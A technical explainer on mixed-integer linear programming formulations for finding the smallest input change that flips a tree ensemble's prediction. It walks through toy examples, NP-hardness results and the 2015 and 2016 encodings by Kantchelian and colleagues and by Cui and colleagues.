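# Mixed-integer linear programming for finding the smallest evasion of a tree ensemble

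## Tree ensembles, the smallest evading change, and integer programs

A decision tree classifies an input by a sequence of yes-or-no tests. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many such trees, often hundreds. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the two common forms. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* that such ensembles remain among the strongest predictors for tabular data. But a small change to one or two features may be enough to flip the predicted class.

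An evading instance is a changed input that the model classifies differently from the original. The minimal evasion is the evading instance closest to the original, and r* is the distance between them. No change smaller than r* alters the model's classification, so r* exactly measures the model's robustness at that input.

Security researchers want to know the size of the smallest evading change because they are concerned with opponents, such as a spammer looking for the smallest edit that gets a message past a filter. Researchers who work on explaining models look for the smallest change to explain a model's decisions. For example, the smallest change to a rejected loan application that would have led to approval is a counterfactual explanation of the rejection. A method that overshoots the minimum would have the applicant make a larger change than necessary.

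Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is a general technique for optimization problems that involve yes-or-no choices. It can find the exact smallest evasion of a tree ensemble because of how trees divide the space of inputs.

### From threshold tests to boxes

An input enters a tree at the root. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed number, the split threshold, and the result decides which branch the input takes. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a numerical value. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write the ensemble's score f(x) as the sum of the values at the leaves that x reaches, one leaf per tree. The predicted class c(x) is 1 if f(x) > 0 and −1 otherwise. In a forest with hard voting, each tree casts one vote for a class, while under soft voting each tree contributes a numerical score. With more than two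 classes, the model keeps one sum per class and picks the class with the largest sum.

A toy model has two features, x₁ and x₂, and two trees. The first tree outputs −2 if x₁ < 5. Otherwise, it outputs −1 if x₂ < 7 and +2 if not. The second tree outputs −1 if x₁ < 8 and +2 if not. The input (2, 3) scores −2 − 1 = −3, so the model assigns it to class −1.

The inputs that reach a leaf form an axis-aligned box. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compute these boxes in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* by walking down the tree. They start with the whole space at the root, and each test on the path to the leaf trims one side of one feature's interval. In the toy model, the +2 leaf of the first tree has the box x₁ ≥ 5, x₂ ≥ 7.

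Now lay all the trees over one another. The thresholds 5 and 8 cut the first feature into three intervals, and the threshold 7 cuts the second into two. That makes six cells, and within a cell every test in every tree has the same outcome, so the score cannot vary:

| Score f(x) | x₁ < 5 | 5 ≤ x₁ < 8 | x₁ ≥ 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ < 7 | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| x₂ ≥ 7 | −3 | +1 | +4 |

In general, a feature with k distinct thresholds has k + 1 intervals, and the number of cells is the product of these interval counts over all features. The model's score is constant within each cell, so its gradient is zero there and does not exist at the edges. An attacker therefore cannot use the usual attack on neural networks, which follows the gradient of the score towards the other class. In this example, a small step from (2, 3) in any direction leaves the score unchanged.

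The same flatness makes an exact answer possible. Changing a feature's value within an interval doesn't change the model's output, so a search for the smallest evasion can go through combinations of intervals instead of every possible input. For each combination, it takes the point nearest to the original.

### Which change is smallest

Kantchelian and colleagues state the problem in one line:

minimize d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x),

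where x is the original input, x′ the changed one and d a distance. They work with four distances:

- L0 is the number of features that change.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single feature.

The toy model has two serious candidates for the smallest evasion of (2, 3). One raises the first feature by 3 and the second by 4, reaching (5, 7). The other raises only the first feature, by 6, reaching (8, 3). Both points score +1.

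| Move from (2, 3) | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to (5, 7) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| to (8, 3) | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

So r* is 1 under L0, 6 under L1, 5 under L2 and 4 under L∞, and the minimal evasion is one point under L0 and L1 and another under L2 and L∞. Typically, minimizing L0 changes very few features, possibly by large amounts, while minimizing L∞ makes small changes to many features. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little without a stated distance, and that distance should reflect how difficult or expensive a change is for the person making it. When all features are binary, there are fewer distinct distances to choose from, because L1 equals L0 and L∞ is 1 for every change.

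The distance to one box is easy to measure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, leave each feature alone if it already lies within the box's interval and otherwise move it to the nearer end. If that end point belongs to the neighboring box, the feature must move slightly further. For a single tree, computing the distance to every leaf box with the other class and taking the shortest gives the size of the smallest evading change. Chen and colleagues show that the work grows only linearly with the size of the tree.

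An ensemble sums the outputs of its trees, so no single leaf decides the class. One has to choose a leaf in every tree so that some input lies in all the chosen boxes at once. The toy model has 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of leaves, one of which is impossible because no input has both x₁ < 5 and x₁ ≥ 8. Chen and colleagues prove that a set of leaf boxes has a common point whenever every two of them overlap, which makes any one combination quick to check, but there are too many combinations to check them all. A modest ensemble of 100 trees with 16 leaves each has 16¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, including impossible ones.

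Starting from any evading instance and improving it step by step often gives a good result, but it does not guarantee the smallest change. Suppose the search in the toy model starts at (8, 3), at L2 distance 6. The point (5, 7) is better, at distance 5, but any path to it through evading inputs must pass through (8, 7), at distance about 7.2, or a point even farther away. A search that accepts only improvements therefore never reaches it. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate the same problem with a three-tree model, which is why their own, faster attack moves from leaf to leaf instead of along the decision boundary.

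### Integer programs and branch-and-bound

A linear program is the problem of choosing values for a set of variables to minimize a linear function of them, subject to linear equations and inequalities. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, a primer from the maker of one of the main commercial solvers, explains that variables restricted to 0 and 1 represent decisions, such as whether to build a warehouse. For a tree ensemble, a 0/1 variable can record whether the changed input lies below a given threshold.

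Trying every combination of 0s and 1s takes too long for all but small problems. A computer that checks a billion combinations per second would need 17 minutes for 40 variables and 31 years for 60 (Vitercik, 2024, lecture notes *Integer programming solvers*).

Solvers avoid most of this work by using the LP relaxation, which is the same program without the whole-number requirement, so a 0/1 variable can also be 0.4. Relaxed programs are much easier to solve. Every solution of the original program is also a solution of the relaxed one, so the relaxed optimum is a lower bound on the true minimum.

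Branch-and-bound, which Land and Doig published in 1960, uses such bounds to search for an optimal whole-number solution. The solver starts with the relaxation. If any 0/1 variables are fractional in the relaxed solution, the solver picks one, creates two branches by fixing it at 0 in one and 1 in the other, and repeats the process on each branch. The best whole-number solution found so far is called the incumbent. The solver drops a branch when its relaxation has no solution, when the relaxed solution is whole, or when the relaxed optimum is no better than the incumbent, since further restrictions cannot improve that optimum.

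An example from Vitercik's notes, restated here as a minimization, shows the steps. Four items have values 15, 12, 4 and 2 and weights 8, 5, 3 and 2. A bag can hold a total weight of up to 10, and the aim is to leave behind as little value as possible.

1. The relaxation packs five-eighths of the first item and all of the second, and leaves 11.6 behind. No packing can do better than that.
2. With the first item left out, the relaxation packs the other three whole and leaves 15 behind. This is a real packing, so it becomes the incumbent.
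3. With the first item packed, the relaxation leaves 13.2. That is below 15, so a better packing might still hide in this branch, and the solver splits it on the second item.
4. With the first item in and the second out, the relaxation leaves 15.3. The incumbent is already better, and the solver drops the branch.
5. With both items in, the weight is 13, and the branch has no solution.

Five small linear programs have proved that 15 is the minimum, though the solver looked at only one complete packing out of sixteen.

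If the run had stopped after step 3, the minimum would still be unknown, but it would lie between 13.2, the lowest bound among the open branches, and 15, the value of a packing already found. The difference, 1.8, is the optimality gap. Stopping an evasion run early bounds r* in the same way. The incumbent is an actual evading instance, so r* is at most its distance, and the lower bound guarantees that no evading instance is closer. If a solver stops with an incumbent of 5 and a bound of 3.5, some change of size 5 evades the model and no change smaller than 3.5 does. (If the program minimizes the squared L2 distance, the bounds on r* are the square roots of these numbers.) *Developing heuristic solution techniques for large-scale unit commitment models* (2025), which studies a large industrial scheduling problem, notes that practitioners often set a positive target gap because closing it completely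 takes more computation.

The formulation of the program strongly affects how quickly the two bounds meet. In the packing example, the first two items together weigh 13, so no valid packing contains both, and one can add the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 without losing any whole-number solution. With this inequality, the first relaxation leaves 15 behind instead of 11.6, so the lower bound equals the true minimum before any branching. Solvers automatically look for such inequalities, called cutting planes, and Gurobi's primer ranks them as the most important single source of progress in the field. Solvers also simplify the program before the search begins and run quick heuristics to find good incumbents early. They have less tightening to do if the encoding's relaxation is tight from the start.

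### What the hardness result means

Branch-and-bound may still have to visit an enormous number of branches, and theory suggests that it sometimes will. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if one can check a proof of "yes" efficiently. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether there is any input to which a given tree ensemble assigns a positive score, regardless of that input's distance from the original.

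Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into trees. An instance is a list of m clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Each variable becomes a feature, with values above 0.5 standing for true. Each clause becomes one tree, which tests the clause's three variables in turn. The clause is false on exactly one path through the tree, and the leaf at the end of that path has the value −m. All other leaves have the value +1. If an assignment satisfies every clause, the score is m. If at least one clause fails, the score is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. Some input therefore gets a positive score exactly when the 3-SAT instance has a solution.

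Approximation does not avoid the worst-case hardness, because a fast algorithm that always found an evading instance within, say, ten times the minimum distance would also decide whether any evading instance exists. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, prove further results of this type for several settings.

For a trained model, though, an evading instance is usually easy to find, because any training example that the model puts in the other class is one. Showing that no closer instance exists can still be hard. Wang and colleagues prove this for ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single test. The highest score that a stump ensemble can reach is easy to find, one feature at a time. But computing the minimal evasion under L1 or L2 is NP-hard, because it includes the general form of the packing problem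 above. Moving a feature across its threshold changes the score by some amount and uses up part of a shared limit on total distance. Under L∞ the features do not share a limit, and under L0 one just picks the most effective features, so both cases are easy for stumps. Once the trees are two or more tests deep, the problem is NP-complete under all four distances.

Unless P = NP, no algorithm is fast on every ensemble, but this worst-case result does not show that the ensembles people actually train are hard. Kantchelian and colleagues make this point right after their proof, which uses trees that encode a logic puzzle rather than trees learned from data. Some special cases take only polynomial time. Chen and colleagues show this for the exact problem with a fixed number of features, although their bound is of little practical use, at about 10³⁵ steps for 100 trees with 16 leaves each and ten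 features. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara and Prezza (2023) instead train ensembles of a restricted form that a polynomial-time algorithm can check within seconds, with some loss of accuracy.

For ordinary ensembles, the evidence has to come from running solvers, and much of it is encouraging. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, reports that exact methods have been particularly successful on tree ensembles because the models' structure suits them. But success on one model is weak evidence of success on another. Kantchelian and colleagues computed optimal evasions for a boosted model of 1,000 trees that tells handwritten 2s from 6s. They then trained a second model of 1,000 trees for the same task, with somewhat deeper trees and with evading instances added to the training data to harden it. After a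 day on a six-core machine, the solver was still opening new branches. For that model they could report only the best solution found in an hour, which gives an upper bound on r*.

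## 2015: the first integer programs

Two groups wrote this problem as an integer program in 2015, about a month apart. *Optimal action extraction for random forests and boosted trees* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2015) appeared in August. It aimed to recommend actions by finding the minimum-cost change that moves an input from an undesirable predicted class to the desired one. In September, Kantchelian and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on evasion. They did not cite the August paper, and they called evasion of tree ensembles an open problem.

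Both groups proved their problem NP-hard and then applied an off-the-shelf solver to it. Their programs differ mainly in how they represent the new value of a feature. Kantchelian and colleagues use a continuous variable, while Cui and colleagues have the solver choose one interval from a list.

### A continuous variable for each feature

In the September preprint, a continuous variable x′ᵢ holds the new value of feature i. Each threshold test "x′ᵢ < t" has a 0/1 threshold variable p, which should equal 1 exactly when the test is true. Nodes that make the same test share one threshold variable. Each leaf has a 0/1 leaf variable l, which should equal 1 exactly when the changed input reaches that leaf. The preprint calls the threshold variables atoms and the leaf variables rules.

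Two inequalities tie a threshold variable to its feature. The preprint prints them, in slightly different letters, as

t(1 − p) + x_min·p ≤ x′ ≤ t·p − ε,

where x_min is the smallest value the feature can take and ε is a guard value, a small positive number that keeps x′ strictly below t. For p = 1 this gives x_min ≤ x′ ≤ t − ε, as intended. For p = 0 it gives t ≤ x′ ≤ −ε, which is impossible for any positive threshold. Taken literally, the formula forces every threshold variable to 1 and admits only inputs that lie below all thresholds. In the toy model the only such cell scores −3, so the program would have no solution. On the preprint's digit images it would demand a nearly blank picture, yet the reported evasions change a median of eight pixels. The slip is therefore almost certainly in the printed formula and not in the code.

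A correct version needs a different upper bound:

t(1 − p) + x_min·p ≤ x′ ≤ (t − ε)p + x_max(1 − p).

Now p = 0 gives t ≤ x′ ≤ x_max. Both sides are big-M constraints, meaning that a 0/1 variable multiplied by a large constant switches them on or off. This is easier to see after rearranging the upper bound:

x′ ≤ t − ε + M(1 − p), with M = x_max − t + ε.

When p = 1, the last term vanishes and x′ must stay below t. When p = 0, the constant raises the limit to x_max, which x′ could not exceed anyway. The lower bound, x′ ≥ t − M′p with M′ = t − x_min, works the same way.

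A leaf whose path has k tests needs k + 1 inequalities. The leaf variable may not exceed the variable of any test on the path, and it must be at least the sum of those variables minus k − 1. Where the path requires a test to fail, 1 − p takes the place of p. For the +2 leaf of the first toy tree, with p₅ for "x₁ < 5" and p₇ for "x₂ < 7", the constraints are

l ≤ 1 − p₅, l ≤ 1 − p₇, l ≥ 1 − p₅ − p₇.

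The last one forces l to 1 when both tests fail, and the other two force it to 0 otherwise.

The misclassification constraint adds up the leaf values. For the toy model, whose five leaves are l₁ to l₅ in order, the constraint is −2l₁ − l₂ + 2l₃ − l₄ + 2l₅ ≥ 0. The preprint counts a score of exactly 0 as class 1, so the inequality doesn't need to be strict when the input starts in class −1.

With integer variables, these constraints describe the ensemble exactly. The LP relaxation is much looser, because a threshold variable can take a fractional value before the feature has moved. Suppose both toy features range from 0 to 10. At x₁ = 2, the lower bound for the test "x₁ < 5" is 2 ≥ 5 − 5p, so p can drop from 1 to 0.6, which is 40% of the crossing, without any change in x₁. Under L1, with ε ignored, the relaxed toy program has a minimum of about 0.98, while the true minimum is 6.

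Unnecessarily large constants make this worse. Setting every M to 100 leaves the whole-number solutions unchanged but lowers the relaxed minimum to 0, so branch-and-bound would start without a useful bound. In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) advise using the smallest valid constant wherever a big-M constraint is needed.

The encoding is also weak because it doesn't directly link two thresholds on the same feature. An input below 5 is also below 8, but the program enforces this only through x′₁. In the relaxation, p₅ can equal 1 while the variable for "x₁ < 8" is 0.75. Kantchelian and colleagues replaced this encoding in 2016 with one built only from thresholds and leaves.

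### Four distances, one of them quadratic

The L1 distance contains absolute values, which are not linear. The preprint gets around this with one non-negative variable bᵢ per feature and the constraints

−bᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ bᵢ.

The program then minimizes the sum of the bᵢ. The constraints allow bᵢ to be larger than the actual change, but minimizing the sum makes the two equal.

For L0, bᵢ becomes a 0/1 variable, and the constraints multiply it by the feature's full range, x_max − x_min. A feature can change only if bᵢ = 1, in which case it can take any value in its range. This is again a big-M constraint with a loose relaxation, in which moving a feature by a tenth of its range counts as only a tenth of a change.

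For L∞, the program keeps the L1 constraints and adds a single variable B with bᵢ ≤ B for every feature. Minimizing B minimizes the largest change.

For L2, the remaining distance, it is enough to minimize the sum of the bᵢ², since this finds the same point as minimizing its square root. The constraints are still linear, but the objective is now quadratic, so the MILP becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program. Kantchelian and colleagues expected this version to be harder to solve, and their experiments confirmed that it was.

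### Size and solving time

For an ensemble of |T| trees with maximum depth J and n features, the preprint bounds the size of the program by

- 2|T|2^J + 2n − |T| variables, and
- (3 + J)|T|2^J + 2n − 2|T| + 1 constraints.

For the boosted digit model, with 1,000 trees of depth at most 4 and 784 features, one per pixel, the bounds break down as follows:

| Part of the program | Variables, at most | Constraints, at most |
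|---|---|---|
| Feature values | 784 | none |
| Threshold tests | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Leaves | 16,000 | 80,000 |
| Distance (L0, L1 or L2) | 784 | 1,568 |
| Misclassification | none | 1 |
| Total | 32,568 | 111,569 |

L∞ needs one more variable and 784 more constraints. Up to 31,000 of the variables are binary, representing tests and leaves, and there are fewer when tests are shared.

The program's size grows in proportion to the number of trees but roughly doubles with each extra level of depth. Kantchelian and colleagues do not consider this a practical problem, since people mostly use trees of depth ten or less. But by the same formulas, a program for 1,000 full trees of depth ten can have about 2 million variables and 13 million constraints.

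They ran Gurobi on a hundred correctly classified test images. Under L0, L1 and L∞ it solved all of them to optimality, with reported times from a few seconds to 30 minutes. Under L2 every run hit the limit of one hour per image, so the L2 figures are incumbents, the best solutions found in that time. These figures are enough to show that a model is easy to evade, but they may exceed r*.

Solving times rose sharply when they tried to harden the model. In each of 60 rounds, they attacked all 11,876 training images with a faster, approximate method that could change up to ten pixels per image, added the successful evasions to the training data, and trained a new model. For models from the later rounds, an exact L0 solution could take several hours, even though these models had the same number of trees and maximum depth as the original and so the same size bounds applied. A plausible explanation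 is that evading the hardened models requires changing far more pixels, so the solver has to rule out many more combinations before its lower bound reaches the best evasion found so far.

The approximate method took less than a second per image, which made retraining feasible. Sixty rounds over the training set require 712,560 attacks. Solving them exactly, one after another, would take 41 days even at five seconds each.

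### Choosing an interval instead of a value

Cui and colleagues wrote for fields such as medical prediction and business intelligence, where a user wants to know what to do about a prediction. Their method covers any model that adds up the outputs of its trees.

Their program has only integer variables. As Parmentier and Vidal restate it, each feature has one 0/1 variable for every interval between neighboring thresholds, and exactly one of that feature's variables equals 1. Each leaf also has a 0/1 variable, and the leaf variables of a tree sum to 1. The toy model needs five interval variables and five leaf variables.

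One constraint per leaf links the leaf variable to the interval variables. For each test on the leaf's path, the constraint sums the variables of the intervals that pass the test. The leaf variable cannot exceed the average of these sums over the path. If the chosen intervals fail even one test, the average is below 1, so the leaf variable must be 0. A final constraint requires the weighted sum of leaf values to reach a target z. A user can set z above the level needed to flip the class to require a more confident prediction.

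The objective is a sum of costs, one for each interval, that the user computes in advance. Each is the cost of moving the feature to the nearest point in the interval. For the toy input (2, 3) and squared L2 distance, the cost is 9 for the interval from 5 to 8 on the first feature, 36 for the interval above 8, and 16 for the upper interval on the second feature. The move to (5, 7) then has a cost of 9 + 16 = 25 and the move to (8, 3) has a cost of 36, the squares of the distances 5 and 6.

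The program stays linear because the squaring happens before the solver starts. Kantchelian and colleagues could have treated L2 in the same way, because their score is also constant within each interval. This might not have brought their L2 runs under an hour, since some of their L0, L1 and L∞ runs took half an hour even though those programs were already linear. The same formulation also covers L0 and L1 with different constants. L∞ is not a sum over features, so it would need an extra variable, as in the preprint.

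Dropping the continuous variables also removes the big-M constraints between features and tests. In the toy model under L1, the relaxation of the interval program gives a lower bound of about 2.73, against 0.98 for the preprint's program. Both are far below 6, and one tiny example is little evidence about large ensembles. The interval program's relaxation can also be the looser one, because it averages over a leaf's tests. If the input moves to 5 ≤ x₁ < 8 but stays below 7 on x₂, it passes one of the two tests for the first tree's +2 leaf, and the relaxed leaf variable can be ½. The preprint gives each test its own constraint, so the variable would be 0 in its program.

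For the digit model, the interval program would need at most 31,784 variables, nearly as many as the preprint's, but only 17,785 constraints. Those constraints are long because each leaf's constraint lists every interval that passes each of its tests.

### How well the interval program worked

Cui and colleagues report in their abstract that existing packages solve the program efficiently. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2016), two of whom co-wrote the 2015 paper, give more detailed timings in *Extracting Actionability from Machine Learning Models by Sub-optimal Deterministic Planning*. They reran the program on random forests for ten datasets, nine of them from the original experiments, with a weighted squared distance as the objective. Average solving times ranged from 4 to 109 seconds. A greedy method, which repeatedly picked one promising change, was much faster, but its plans had objective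 values between 1.9 and 36 times the optimum.

Despite these times, Lyu and colleagues call the integer program very slow. Their own planning method finds a solution in about a tenth of a second or less and matches the optimal cost on eight of the ten datasets. But it relies on precomputed solutions, and for one dataset they put the preparation time at 71 days on a thousand processor cores. A user with only a few inputs to explain is better off waiting a minute or two for the exact solution.

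Solution time probably depends more on the number of intervals than on the number of features, since each interval needs a variable. A dataset with six features took 30 seconds on average, while one with 123 took under 8. Parmentier and Vidal's later tests of a reimplementation fit this explanation. On forests of 100 trees with depth at most 5, the reimplementation took 70 seconds or less on average for six of eight datasets and exceeded a 15-minute limit on the other two, which had by far the most numerical features.

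When the solver finishes, the 2015 program gives an optimal result for the stated cost. Lyu and colleagues recognize this, as do Parmentier and Vidal, but Khouna and colleagues incorrectly list the program among early heuristics that do not fully solve the optimization problem.

Lyu and colleagues point out that the program is formulated as if each action changed only one feature. When a credit card company sends a promotion, it changes both the number of promotions a customer has received and their accumulated effect, so adding separate costs for the two features misstates the cost of the action.

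Another problem is that the program can set a measurement to a value that stands for missing data. This happens in the example that comes with *OAE*, a third-party Python implementation on PyPI. The example trains a forest of ten trees on nine measurements of breast tumors, then uses the program to find the fewest changes that turn a malignant prediction into a benign one. The solver finds a plan with two changes, which raises the predicted probability of a benign tumor from 0 to 0.6. One of the changes sets a measurement to −1, the example's code for a missing value.

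## 2016: an encoding built only from thresholds and leaves

The integer program that Kantchelian and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in June 2016 differs from the one in their preprint. The new program has a 0/1 variable for each split threshold and a variable for each leaf, but none for feature values. It uses only the threshold variables to compute the distance.

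This removes the big-M constraints that tied feature values to tests and made the preprint's relaxation loose. Kantchelian and colleagues say the new encoding is slightly more complex, but report that it gave tight formulations and acceptable running times for all common models.

### Threshold variables in order

The threshold variables have the same meaning as in the preprint. Suppose the ensemble compares a feature with K distinct thresholds, sorted so that τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_K. A value below τ₁ is also below τ₂, and so on up the list. The program states this directly:

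p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K.

These K − 1 inequalities allow only patterns in which any zeros come before any ones. There are K + 1 such patterns, one for each interval the thresholds create. If p₁ to p_i are 0 and the rest are 1, the feature lies at or above τ_i and below τ_{i+1}.

The two-tree model from the introduction, which compares x₁ with 5 in one tree and with 8 in the other, shows why the ordering is needed. Without it, the solver could set p₅ = 1 and p₈ = 0, which describes a number below 5 that is also at least 8. The first tree would then output −2 and the second +2, for a total of 0, which satisfies the misclassification constraint. No input matches this solution, but under L1 the program would report a minimum of 3 instead of the true minimum of 6.

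The ordering also shrinks the search. A boosted model of 1,000 trees with depth 4 has up to 15,000 tests. If these are spread evenly over 784 pixels, each pixel has about 19 thresholds. The ordering reduces the possible patterns of a pixel's 19 0/1 variables from 524,288 to 20.

Features that can take only certain values need fewer variables. For a feature that is always 0 or 1, every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same test, so one variable is enough. For a whole-number feature, "below 1.2" and "below 1.8" are the same test. If the program kept separate variables for them, the solver could place the feature between 1.2 and 1.8, where it has no legal value.

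### One active leaf per tree

Each leaf has a variable l between 0 and 1, and the leaf variables of a tree add up to 1. Two further constraints at each internal node connect the leaves to the tests. Write T for the sum of the leaf variables below the node's "true" branch and F for the sum below its "false" branch. At the root, the constraints are equalities:

T = p = 1 − F.

The changed input always passes through the root, so the active leaf lies on the "true" side exactly when the root's test is true. At every other node the constraints are weaker:

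T ≤ p ≤ 1 − F.

If p = 0, no leaf on the "true" side can be active, and if p = 1, no leaf on the "false" side can be.

Equalities would be wrong below the root, because the input may never reach the node. In the two-tree model, the input (2, 3) goes straight from the root of the first tree to the leaf worth −2. The node that tests "x₂ < 7" is not on its path, but the test still has a truth value, and p₇ = 1 because 3 is below 7. An equality would require the leaf on the "true" side of that node to be active as well. The inequalities allow both leaves below the node to be 0. In full, the first tree has the constraints

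l₁ + l₂ + l₃ = 1,
l₁ = p₅ = 1 − (l₂ + l₃),
l₂ ≤ p₇ ≤ 1 − l₃,

and the second has l₄ + l₅ = 1 and l₄ = p₈ = 1 − l₅.

A reviewer of the paper by Kantchelian and colleagues asked whether it was redundant to list both that an active leaf excludes all others in its tree and that exactly one leaf is active. The properties differ, since a tree with no active leaf satisfies only the first. However, a program could leave out the equation requiring the leaf variables to add up to 1, because the root equalities already imply it.

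Summing over whole subtrees makes the relaxation much tighter. The preprint limited each leaf variable separately and did not constrain their total. In a tree of depth 4 with every test variable set to ½, the preprint's constraints allow each of the 16 leaf variables to lie anywhere between 0 and ½. The relaxed program can therefore count half of every positive leaf value and none of any negative one, which may give a score far above what the tree can output. In the 2016 program, the 16 variables must sum to 1, so the relaxed output is always a weighted average of real leaf values.

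The misclassification constraint has the same form as in the preprint. For an input with a positive score, the inequality points the other way.

The published paper assigns class 1 only when the score is strictly above 0, but its constraint also accepts a score of exactly 0, which belongs to the original class −1. Such ties are rare when leaf values are arbitrary decimals but common in a hard-voting forest with an even number of trees. A safe program therefore requires the score to exceed 0 by a small margin.

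The constraint also covers only two classes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who released an implementation with their 2019 paper on training robust trees, extended it by targeting each class other than the predicted one. For each target, the constraint only has to require that the target's score be at least as high as the original class's. The target need not outscore the remaining classes, because any input on which some class outscores the original is an evasion. The smallest result over all targets is then the minimal evasion, apart from ties. A model that recognizes ten digits has nine targets per image.

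### Why every solution describes a real input

The program never mentions the changed input x′, so it needs an argument that a solution always corresponds to one.

Any assignment of 0/1 values to the threshold variables that respects the ordering picks out one interval for each feature. The interval is not empty, because the thresholds are distinct. Each test involves only one feature, so we can choose any value from each interval independently. These values form an input x′ whose test results are exactly the values of the threshold variables.

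If the test at the root of a tree is true for x′, then p = 1 and every leaf variable on the "false" side is 0; if it is false, every leaf variable on the "true" side is 0. The same happens at each node on the path x′ takes, so only the leaf it reaches can have a positive variable. Since the tree's leaf variables add up to 1, that variable equals 1. The weighted sum in the misclassification constraint is therefore f(x′), the model's score.

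Conversely, every input gives a solution of the tree constraints. Each threshold variable takes the result of its test, and each leaf variable is 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. At a node on the input's path, one of T and F is 1 and agrees with the test. At any other node both are 0, and the constraints reduce to 0 ≤ p ≤ 1. The constraints therefore allow exactly the variable assignments that inputs produce.

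Once the threshold variables are 0 or 1, the constraints force the leaf variables to be 0 or 1 too, even if they are not declared as integers. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore declare the leaf variables continuous, which gives the solver fewer variables to branch on, and they say this improves solving time. Threshold variables are probably better to branch on. Fixing one settles a test in every tree that uses that threshold, and through the ordering it may settle tests at other thresholds, while fixing a leaf variable at 0 rules out only one leaf of one tree. Other formulations, such as the one in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025), declare the leaf variables binary, which doesn't change the set of solutions.

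### Fixed costs instead of feature values

As in the program by Cui and colleagues, the cheapest move of a feature into interval i has a fixed cost c_i. The intervals are numbered from 0 for the lowest to K for the highest. If x is the feature's original value, then under L1:

- c_i = 0 for the interval that contains x;
- c_i = τ_i − x for an interval above x;
- c_i = x − τ_{i+1} for an interval below x, plus a guard value.

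For squared L2 one squares these numbers. For L0 each of them becomes 1, except the 0 for staying put. The feature's contribution to the objective is then

c_K + Σ (c_{i−1} − c_i) p_i, summed over i from 1 to K.

To check the formula, suppose the feature lies in interval i. Then p₁ to p_i are 0 and the others are 1, which leaves

c_K + (c_i − c_{i+1}) + (c_{i+1} − c_{i+2}) + … + (c_{K−1} − c_K).

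Everything cancels except c_i, as it should.

In the two-tree model, the first feature has squared costs of 0, 9 and 36, and the formula gives 36 − 9p₅ − 27p₈. This is 0 when both variables are 1, 9 when only p₈ is 1, and 36 when both are 0. The second feature adds 16 − 16p₇.

The longer version of the paper by Kantchelian and colleagues uses the same weights in principle, but its printed equations contain an indexing error that shifts each weight by one place from the original interval downwards. Taken literally, the equations let a feature drop into the next lower interval without increasing the objective. The objectives for the paper's worked example are correct in this respect, so the error looks like a slip in the write-up. The formula above avoids it.

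The L2 problem is also linear in the 2016 paper. In the preprint it was quadratic, and every run hit the time limit. Kantchelian and colleagues report optimal evasions in 2016 under all four distances for their boosted model and random forest, but not for the hardened model. The new constraints probably contributed along with the new objective, so the improvement doesn't show the effect of either one alone.

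The L∞ distance still needs one extra continuous variable, b. The program minimizes b, subject to one constraint per feature that keeps that feature's L1 cost expression at most b.

Cui and colleagues use one 0/1 variable per interval instead of one per threshold, but the two representations are interchangeable. With p₀ = 0 and p_{K+1} = 1, the variable for interval i is p_{i+1} − p_i, which equals 1 for the interval where the zeros end and the ones begin. The ordering constraint is equivalent to requiring that no interval variable be negative, and summing each interval's cost times its variable gives the formula above. The substantive difference between the two programs is how they link features to leaves. Cui and colleagues average over the tests on a leaf's path, while the 2016 program sums over the leaves below each node.

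On the two-tree model under L1, the relaxation of the 2016 program has a minimum of 30/7, or about 4.29, compared with 2.73 for the interval program and 0.98 for the preprint's. The true minimum is 6. Part of the gain over the preprint comes from the objective. Lowering p₅ from 1 to 0.6 now adds 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to the objective, whereas it added nothing in the preprint's program.

### A tree small enough to solve by hand

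Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate their encoding with a single tree and two features, x₀ and x₁. The root tests x₀ < 2, with variable p₀. If this is true, the next test is x₀ < 1, with variable p₁, and the leaves are worth −2 (true) and +1 (false). If the root's test is false, the next test is x₁ < 1, with variable p₂, and the leaves are worth −1 (true) and +2 (false). (Their figure caption gives the third leaf value as 1, but the constraint uses −1.)

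The original input is (0, 3). It reaches the leaf worth −2, so an evasion has to raise the score to at least 0. With leaf variables l₁ to l₄ in order, the program under L1 is:

minimize 2 − p₀ − p₁ + 2p₂ subject to

- p₁ ≤ p₀
- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1
- l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄)
- l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂
- l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄
- −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0

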